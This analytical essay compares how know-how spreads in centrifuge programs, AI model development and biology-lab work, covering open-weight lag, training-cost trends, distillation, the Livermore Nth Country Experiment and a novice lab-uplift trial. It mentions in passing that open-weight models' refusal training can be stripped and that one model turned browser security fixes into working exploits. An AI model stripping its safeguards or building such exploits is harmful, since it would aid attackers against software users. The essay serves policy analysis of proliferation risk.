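European and American specialists at a workshop in Berlin in April 2018 expected 3D printing to bring "a shift, not elimination" of tacit knowledge, according to the Stanley Center's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2019). Industry would need fewer conventional machinists and more people who could design parts on a computer, make the powders and run the printers. One participant said that developing a new printed metal part can take years. It was also hard to make the same part consistently, even on the same printer. But design files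 and automated tools do capture some skill, according to the summary, so people can increasingly send tacit knowledge digitally. Volpe and Kroenig were right that some skill goes into the file, but they seem to have greatly overestimated how much.

Grant Christopher, a researcher at King's College London, is hard to place on either side. Nelson praises an article in which Christopher proposed controls on printers that could use maraging steel, so Christopher evidently took the danger seriously. He then set out to assess whether off-the-shelf printers could produce centrifuge parts in *Use of 3D Printing to Bypass Nuclear Export Controls* (2016). Montgomery cites Christopher's article as evidence that printing requires a lot of tacit knowledge. These positions are compatible, since a government might want to control a tool that only a few skilled countries could misuse.

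Centrifuges are also poorly suited to 3D printing, which works best for complicated shapes in small numbers. An enrichment plant needs thousands of nearly identical rotors, which are simple tubes. According to the Berlin workshop's summary, printing some centrifuge parts was feasible, but they might not perform well enough and would cost more than conventional ones at the scale of most plants. A 2017 paper from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that even a terrorist group that wanted only one or a few units would make its task harder by developing a new manufacturing method for them.

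Montgomery expects 3D printing to have a small net effect on proliferation, citing its slow speed, trouble with larger parts and the manual work needed before and after printing. Printing may also leave an adversary with as many clues as before. Orders for special powders could give a program away, as orders for aluminium tubes have done, and a building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of conventionally made centrifuges.

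He also writes that there is no evidence that printing has increased the risk of proliferation, but his source is a report from 2017. The Berlin discussion is nearly as old. One participant there said industry's goals for the following ten years included cheaper controls and checks on quality during printing. Such checks would address the inconsistency that made printing unsuitable for rotors. The subject was still open in February 2026, when the UN's disarmament research institute convened experts to examine how printing was changing security (UNIDIR 2026). The older assessments are good reasons to doubt that printing had closed the gap by 2018, but weaker reasons to think it can't do so later.

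### AI as an engineering assistant

AI could affect the gap differently, because it might reduce the number of failures as well as the cost of each one. In the illustration, fewer failures would save time and lower the risk of discovery. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expects a contest between technologies that help states build weapons and technologies that help others detect them, and thinks AI speeds up the first group partly through "knowledge substitution". Bajema and Zarka (2026), in *Revolution or Evolution*, also argue that AI is changing a field in which weapons have traditionally depended on human expertise as well as materials and facilities. Montgomery suggests more specifically that AI could help engineers prototype centrifuge parts quickly, but he describes no case in which it has.

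The centrifuge record suggests that such help would matter most where engineers lacked advice that could fit in a sentence, such as to wear gloves or that a slow rotor might be out of balance. An AI system trained on the literature of related trades, such as vacuum engineering, could plausibly offer many suggestions of this kind. Stemmler had to fly to Baghdad to offer them, and he forgot things. If much of the missing know-how is absent from centrifuge documents but written down by engineers in other fields, a good assistant could close a large part of the gap.

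An AI assistant would help less where the engineer doesn't know what to report. Stemmler recognized a poor vacuum at Rashdiya by its sound, but an assistant could have diagnosed it only if someone had mentioned the noise or placed a microphone there. A workshop that measured little would therefore get little from AI advice until it had better instruments. Advice also wouldn't have removed the fear of punishment that may have led Iraqi engineers to order needlessly exact parts.

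AI may also help the people looking for secret plants. Montgomery mentions that it could identify likely centrifuge production sites, though he cites a machine-learning project that searched news articles for signs of proliferation and missed known risks. Nobody has yet shown whether AI helps the people looking for secret plants more than the people building them.

### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

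Centrifuges have been getting cheaper and easier to read about for half a century, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. If missing know-how were the main reason, countries that mastered the centrifuge would usually have built a bomb. Kemp studied centrifuge development in twenty countries, and at least eleven of them have no bomb, since only nine states do. Even if poor skills or weak institutions explain why Iraq, Libya and Iran have none, at least eight other countries need a different explanation.

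Kemp thinks most of these countries were content to be able to build a weapon if they ever needed one. He told MIT News that states such as Italy and Sweden had good relations with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, and that a bomb would have put those relations at risk without protecting the states from any real threat. Designing a weapon also takes know-how, but that requirement is unlikely to have stopped countries with such strong industries.

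The effect of treaties is harder to assess, because a government that doesn't want the bomb has little reason not to sign. Jenkins credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 with much of the restraint. He wrote in 2014 that only nine members had engaged in secret nuclear activities or were suspected of doing so, and that all but Iraq and Syria had given them up well short of a weapon. His count seems to leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Still, the treaty provides for inspections, so a member state that wants a secret plant has to hide it from inspectors.

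Experts disagree about how easily such a plant could be hidden. Kemp told MIT News that producing weapon material can leave clues, whereas people could assemble the weapon itself "even in a big kitchen". Montgomery points out that heat probably helped analysts find a secret North Korean enrichment site at Kangson. But a plant that runs on one diesel generator gives off little heat, so this clue is least useful for finding the small, cheap plants that worry Kemp. Montgomery expects governments to respond to new dangers, as they did by tightening export controls after discovering Iraq's program and Khan's network. But the Stanley Center notes that suppliers can take several years to turn a proposed control into national rules, and printing or AI may change faster than that.

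A lack of know-how explains why some determined states took so long better than it explains why they failed. Iraq had no working centrifuge plant when the 1991 war ended its program, and Libya had none when it decided to make a deal to give up its program. Lack of skill did not defeat either program by itself, but it gave other governments time to act. Pakistan and North Korea also needed years, but nobody stopped them in that time.

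Difficulty may also have kept some countries from starting, and a count of programs leaves them out. Iraq and Libya both rejected the centrifuge as too hard in the early 1980s, before they changed their minds. Other governments may have made the same judgement and never reconsidered it. Cheap tools and a competent AI adviser could lead them to try, even if the work turned out to be nearly as hard as before.

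## How fast AI capability spreads from its first developers

AI capability has spread much faster than the centrifuge. Iran needed twelve years to get from its first centrifuge drawings to a test with uranium. Since 2023, anyone with suitable computers has usually been able to download an AI model about as good as the world's best from a few months to a year earlier. AI developers also depend on skill that their papers leave out, but AI has spread faster in large part because a finished model is a file, which others can copy without having that skill.

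### Drawings, parts and the finished machine

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Computers process an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts the text well. Further training improves the model at tasks such as mathematics or programming.

Most of what a developer needs to build a powerful AI model has a counterpart in a centrifuge program. Research papers and published code are like the drawings, specialised chips and training data are like the parts and materials, and experience with large training runs is like a machinist's skill. Engineers have to keep thousands of chips busy, notice when a run is going wrong, and judge whether a method that worked in a small test will work in a large one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and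 the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that having the chips does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at this scale is a hard engineering problem that requires talented researchers.

The weights correspond to the finished machine, but the comparison breaks down there because a computer can copy weights exactly, while a factory has to make every centrifuge separately and any of them can fail. In the earlier illustration of a centrifuge with a hundred steps, the better workshop had to build about 4,100 machines to get 1,500 good ones. If it could copy a centrifuge like a file, it would need fewer than three attempts on average to get one that worked, and could then copy that one 1,499 times. The worse workshop would need about 170 attempts. That is too many for a developer who spends $100 million on each attempt, so skill still matters to whoever trains the model, though much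 less to people who get a copy afterwards.

Libya's engineers took about three years to run one of the assembled centrifuges they had bought. Someone who downloads a released AI model can load it with standard software, and mainly needs enough chips. Someone who steals a closed model's weights might have more trouble, because the developer does not publish the code that goes with them. But the thief would still skip the training, which takes most of the know-how. Pilz and colleagues think competitors, governments and major terrorist groups may try to steal weights. A thief who succeeded would have a working model but not the experience to train a better one.

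### Running a model and changing it

The know-how a follower needs depends on its goal, and running someone else's model takes the least. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the five models with the most weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and all open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights. Users do not always need a data centre. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best performance of a year or less before.

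The same list includes a more alarming result from October 2026. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Researchers ran the model, so the result shows that skilled users no longer need a closed model for such work, but not that a beginner could have done it.

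Altering a model takes more skill than running it but far less than training one from scratch. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that people who have the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The developer cannot monitor or ban these users. Governments could stop a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, but neither they nor the developer can recover every copy of a model's weights after release.

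Users can also add abilities. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used its model R1 to generate about 800,000 worked examples and trained several smaller, existing models on them. According to Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), the version with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 per cent, while the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. So a small team can transfer much of a strong model's ability on such tests to a weaker model, though less of it transfers to smaller models.

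A developer that wants to reproduce last year's best capability without using another developer's weights has to do a large training run itself. To reach the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given date, it has to do so before anyone else has shown that the result is possible. Both require experience that downloading weights does not provide.

### How far open-weight models lag

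Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. On this index, the best open-weight model lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This rule is lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in as few as 5 per cent of recalculations with resampled test scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

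AISI measured the lag on cyberattacks, where a short delay leaves defenders little time. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has few simulations of this kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

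| Test | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI's cyber tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
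| Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. The general lag grew slightly while AISI's cyber lag shrank, and the October cyber figure comes from a different test, so it does not show that the gap widened again. The averages also hide large differences between cases. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. DeepSeek's R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model (a type that works through a problem at length before answering), but it did not fully catch up with that model.

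A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, a level a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached it, the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI warned that its lag figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large advances that two closed models made in April 2026.

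The true lag may well be longer than these tests suggest. Developers can tune a model to published benchmarks, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag would be closer to eight months. However, private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some companies that host open-weight models run degraded versions of them. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't measure how far open models lag behind those.

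The lag also depends on which developers choose to publish their weights. Ho reports that the Chinese company Baidu moved to open weights, citing DeepSeek's example, while Alibaba keeps its best models closed and Meta has been backing away from open release. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing their weights, the measured lag would grow immediately, even if none of them had lost any skill.

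These companies are not beginners either, so an open-weight lag of four months is a poor guide to how long a new team with the same chips would take to train a comparable model. It is a fair guide only to how long users wait to download one. The figures also omit teams that tried and gave up, just as Kemp's list may omit failed centrifuge projects.

### The falling cost of repeating a capability

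Anyone who trains a model can usually reach an old capability much more cheaply than the first developer did. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

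Costs fall partly because chips improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought doubled roughly every two years. Better methods and data also let developers reach the same result with less compute (fewer arithmetic operations), but researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens.

One approach is to fit an equation that relates a model's performance to its compute and its date. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which Ho now calls "clearly false". In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. But a 2025 study by Whitfill and others also found a rate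 of about threefold a year, and a second paper by Ho and colleagues that year found sixfold.

The other approach is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute needed falls. Aaron Scher did this at a series of score levels, using models from 2023 to 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. The median fall across these levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was nearly 60-fold.

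Scher's figures for individual levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that such a wide range showed the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that the result depended on two models that had used a great deal of compute for their ability. Scher reran the calculation without them, and the weighted average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought Scher's figures were too high, partly because developers tune later models more closely to the tests. The critic's own forecast was a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following year, so the two disagreed less than it had first seemed.

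A single model that uses compute inefficiently can badly distort this method's results. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used perhaps a fifth of the compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall 244-million-fold in a year, which is implausible.

The table shows how many years each estimate implies for the cost of training a given capability to fall from $100 million to $1 million. This is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year. The last column gives the result for both ends of the error range.

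| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Error range | Years from $100m to $1m | Years across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 | 1.1 to 11 |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 4.2 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.6 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Ho's own best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | – | 1.7 | – |
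| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | – | 1.1 | – |
| Scher's forecast for the next year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 6.6 |

The central estimates differ by about three years, which is a long time for a government preparing for a dangerous capability. Cheaper chips shorten all the times a little. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, 4.2 years becomes 3.2 and 1.7 becomes 1.5.

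But the $1 million covers only the final training run. The team also has to pay for failed experiments, as a centrifuge program has to pay for wrecked rotors, and for its researchers. Ho puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so twenty of them would cost $7 million a year, or $2 million to $4 million at DeepSeek's rates. As computing gets cheaper, the people who know how to use it account for a larger share of the total cost.

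The table may also overstate the savings for a team with $1 million. Ho thinks that some of the measured savings come from methods that help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a very small run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. Followers can also train on text produced by a leader's model. The estimates usually count only the follower's compute, so a model that costs $1 million to train this way may depend on one that cost $100 million.

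### Chips and money without enough experience

Developers that use more compute do not always build better models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, a bigger difference than Ho assumed, yet it scored 147.4 on the index to GPT-5's 150. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4 and scored 146.5 with less than 1 per cent of Grok 4's estimated compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the scores are close enough that their order could be wrong. DeepSeek could also use ideas that had become public in those five months. But a hundredfold difference in compute for nearly the same score is hard to explain unless some developers are much better than others at turning compute into capability.

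Meta had money, chips and the published literature, but it took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama 3.1. Ho notes that Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning the open release of its largest Llama 4 model. It then recruited many AI researchers, and in April 2026 it released a closed model, Muse Spark, that scored within three points of the best model on Epoch AI's list at that date. This is what one would expect if experienced people carry the missing know-how. But Meta was also buying more chips, so the recovery does not show how much the new staff contributed.

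High pay at AI companies is weak evidence of tacit knowledge. Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, which suggests that companies think experience is scarce. But a company may also pay for raw talent, or to keep a rival from hiring someone who knows its secrets, and those secrets might be easy to write down.

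Followers' use of compute provides better evidence. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), both Chinese companies with far less compute than the leaders, still use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. They could skip most of this work if papers and downloaded models contained everything they needed to know. Iraq's engineers likewise had the drawings but still had to find out what worked in their own workshops.

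Small experiments do not always predict what will work in large training runs, which makes experience with large runs more valuable. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review of past advances, which found that the biggest ones needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. Centrifuge engineers face a similar problem when a machine that ran well alone fails in a cascade.

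Large training runs are also getting more expensive, so fewer organisations can learn from them. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Ho expects the leading companies to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. A follower with equally good methods may never be able to afford the run it needs to learn more.

Leading AI companies have also become more secretive. In 2019 OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues wrote that by then such advances spread mainly when employees changed companies. Much of what followers lack is therefore secret information that could be written down, like the specifications Iraq bought from Stemmler, and an employee who remembers it can pass it on quickly after leaving.

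### How training know-how gets out

Developers behind the AI frontier have repeatedly caught up too quickly for most of the knowledge they lacked to be the kind that takes years of practice to acquire. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, reports that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China. A month earlier, the American government had restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China. But Epoch AI found that Chinese models have since trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, and never by more than 14.

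Just knowing that something is possible helps others reproduce it. In late 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaFold 2, a much improved program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small group of academics knew only the broad outline of its design, but within seven months they had their own program, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 per cent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. None of Collins's laser builders got that far from written sources alone. But the academics were specialists in the same problem, and a programmer can test a change without waiting for a workshop to make a part.

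Reasoning models spread even faster. Several developers had their own within months of OpenAI's first. Ho had heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic managed it in about two weeks. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, though their figure for o1 is largely a guess. A tenfold saving in four months is equivalent to a thousandfold saving in a year, far more than Scher's highest overall figure, so general progress cannot explain R1. DeepSeek may have been unusually good at this work, it may have learned from other companies' models, or the guess about o1 may be wrong.

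Researchers who change employers take their skill and secrets with them, but they move to leaders as well as to followers. Some left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral AI, but many others have moved from universities to the companies with the most chips, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring helped Iraq because its German advisers knew far more than its own engineers. Hiring helps an AI follower less if the leaders can hire away its best people.

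Technical reports also help richer and poorer developers alike. DeepSeek has published methods for saving memory and for training reasoning models, which richer rivals can use as easily as poorer ones. A few developers have also published records of the training itself. In 2022 Meta released the logbook kept by the engineers who trained OPT-175B, including crashes and restarts. Such a logbook records failures that a finished paper usually leaves out, so it can put some tacit knowledge in writing. But a new team cannot learn from it what will go wrong when they train a much larger model on different chips.

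AI capability may spread most through the leading developers' own products. A company can put millions of questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might have yielded 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek's smaller models needed only about 4 billion tokens from its R1 model. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies want the government to regulate distillation, so Anthropic is not a neutral source.

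A developer can train directly on another model's answers, which makes them more useful than the sample missile engines that Iraq tried to copy. Ho guesses that this method, called distillation, lets a follower get close to a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, and saves much more for a narrow skill. He doubts that it can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Training a good reasoning model also seems to require a lot of trial and error by the model itself, so the follower still has to build the systems for that.

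A follower that relies on distillation also depends on the leader to keep improving and selling access. If leaders offered their best models only to selected customers, the lag could grow even if the follower's engineers were as good as before. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that the follower could reach the frontier alone. A follower with a long lag may have the skill but lack chips. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening, and Ho expects export controls to keep it from narrowing much in the next two or three years.

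### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Pilz and colleagues explain how a capability can spread to more people while its first developer stays ahead. In their model, performance p depends on investment i as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h turns dollars into computing operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, so each year a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and the same investment buys better performance (the performance effect). Small developers benefit mainly from the access effect, while large ones use the performance effect to reach capabilities nobody has had before.

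If the cost of training a model to a given capability falls sixfold a year, a team with $1 million can match a $100 million model after about 2.6 years. If the leader's spending grows about 2.8-fold a year, as OpenAI's did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the leader will by then be spending $1.4 billion on a training run, and each dollar will go 100 times further. The small team will have the old capability, but the leader's spending advantage will have grown from 100-fold to 1,400-fold.

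In their 2023 model, Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time and that nobody can use an AI system they did not train. They then relax both assumptions. Secret methods and larger budgets extend the leader's advantage, while released or stolen weights let a follower skip the cost of training. The advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a natural limit. Once a program recognises handwritten digits more than 99 per cent of the time, a richer developer can improve it only slightly, and others catch up. Leaders may extend their advantage if their own AI systems speed up their research.

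The gap between leader and follower matters to a company trying to sell the best model, but an attacker may need only a model that is good enough for the attack. Libya's centrifuge designs were long out of date, but that would not have made a Libyan bomb any less destructive.

A leader can still use its advantage to protect other people if it acts in time. Companies with the newest models can look for weaknesses in their software and repair them before an open-weight model can find them, and on AISI's figures they have four to seven months to do it. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. For example, they say, even a very capable program for predicting the behaviour of proteins might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one.

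## Trials of how far written instructions carry people and AI systems

The histories of centrifuge programs and AI companies can't isolate the effect of know-how, because a struggling team may lack skill, money, parts and good managers all at once. Trials can isolate it better, because researchers give people or AI systems the written record and most of the other things they need, then see how far they get. Researchers have run such trials in bomb design, laboratory biology and AI research.

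### A bomb design from the library

In the spring of 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Livermore called this the Nth Country Experiment, because analysts used "Nth country" for any further state that might get the bomb. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records, which are heavily redacted.

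The physicists could read anything public and use the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because in person they could have seen from an expert's expression that they were on the wrong track. Collins's laser builders could telephone someone who had succeeded, so the Livermore rules were a stricter test of what people can do with documents.

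Livermore expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years, and a "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. In a notice, the State Department called the result a workable design. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told the two men that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

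At least for a first, basic weapon, this counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that nuclear weapon design depends on skills that people cannot learn from documents. But the physicists already had research skills they had learned by working beside other physicists. Frank said they were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report had a section on possible security leaks there and in the open literature. Censors removed the details, so outsiders can't tell how much any leaks helped.

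The physicists never built anything, and the premise of the experiment was that their imaginary country already had the workshops and plants to make five to ten weapons a year. According to the records, the plutonium facilities would cost about $60 million at the time, need several hundred staff and take about $10 million a year to run. One year of production would therefore take roughly a hundred times as much labour as the design had. Iraq, Libya and Iran had most of their trouble with production, which this experiment did not test. Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find "the transfer of knowledge and understanding" much harder.

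### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of hands-on laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

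All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the draw, as well as safety training, but no one taught them biology. They had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and a list of supplies that included useless items. They had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did, and five of the 76 without. Both groups did much worse than anyone had predicted:

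| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore good evidence that the forecasts were too high, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the models had no effect.

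In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent credible interval, which should contain the true figure with 95 per cent probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have no effect or even reduce the chance of success, but a threefold benefit is unlikely. The group with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so the models may have helped people to start tasks that they then failed to finish.

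The most surprising result came from the task of growing cells, which requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells are healthy. People usually learn these from a mentor. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill generally spreads this way, and that reading the entire internet is no substitute. Yet 55 per cent of the novices without language models and 69 per cent of those with them completed the task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A video can show how a biologist's hands move, which a written method can't, so a recording may now be enough to teach some skills that once required a teacher. Revill and Jefferson have argued that information technology has partly eroded the tacit knowledge involved in biological weapons.

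Much of the failure happened at the computer instead. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' chats and notebooks from one task, in which people had to choose the right DNA before assembling it. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which suggested that poor hands-on skill was the problem. But the notebooks showed that many had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from these 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 per cent.

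The true rate for an average novice given the right advice may be lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and his co-authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND, a research organisation. SecureBio helped create a leading test of AI models' virology knowledge, so it has some stake in whether such knowledge matters. Still, their correction shows that the trial was a poor test of whether correct advice is enough, because the models often gave wrong advice about a problem that someone could have solved entirely on a computer.

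Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They therefore expect a new trial could find a larger benefit, but did not run one. The 2025 trial also left out some obstacles a real program would face. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish.

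### Good answers and failed experiments

The models used in the trial had done well on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed in 2025. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as a test of practical troubleshooting for laboratory experiments. A good score therefore looks like evidence of knowledge that textbooks leave out.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the scores as of May 2026. About three dozen leading virologists, each answering part of the test, averaged 22 per cent. Novices with help from language models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. However, the novices in the laboratory trial got little measurable benefit from slightly older models.

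One reason is that an expert wrote the questions, chose which symptoms to mention and described them in the right terms, which is a large part of the diagnosis. A novice may not notice the important symptom, such as the noise that Stemmler recognised at Rashdiya, or know that it is unusual.

Novices also can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An experienced virologist might have rejected those answers at once. The same problem may explain why novices with models scored about half as high on the written test as the models alone, although the two results may come from different models or questions.

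Errors also compound in the laboratory. Suppose a project requires five independent decisions and a model gives the right advice on each 60 per cent of the time. The model would score 60 per cent on a test, but someone who followed all its advice would get all five decisions right only about 8 per cent of the time. A worker who can see which step failed can retry it, but one who sees only that the whole experiment failed has the same problem as the workshop whose centrifuges have five faults each.

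Developers now acknowledge this limitation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new model with one of the highest scores, says the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a harmful project from start to finish. Beam answered only text questions, but 172 of the 279 questions in the version its developers cite require interpreting images, which is closer to laboratory work than reading descriptions of them.

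Newer tests try to resemble daily laboratory work more closely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks with raw experimental data, partly because images chosen for scientific papers may hide how ambiguous ordinary results are. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) used 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. They gave each AI system the evidence available at the time, withheld the scientists' decisions, and asked what to do next. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria.

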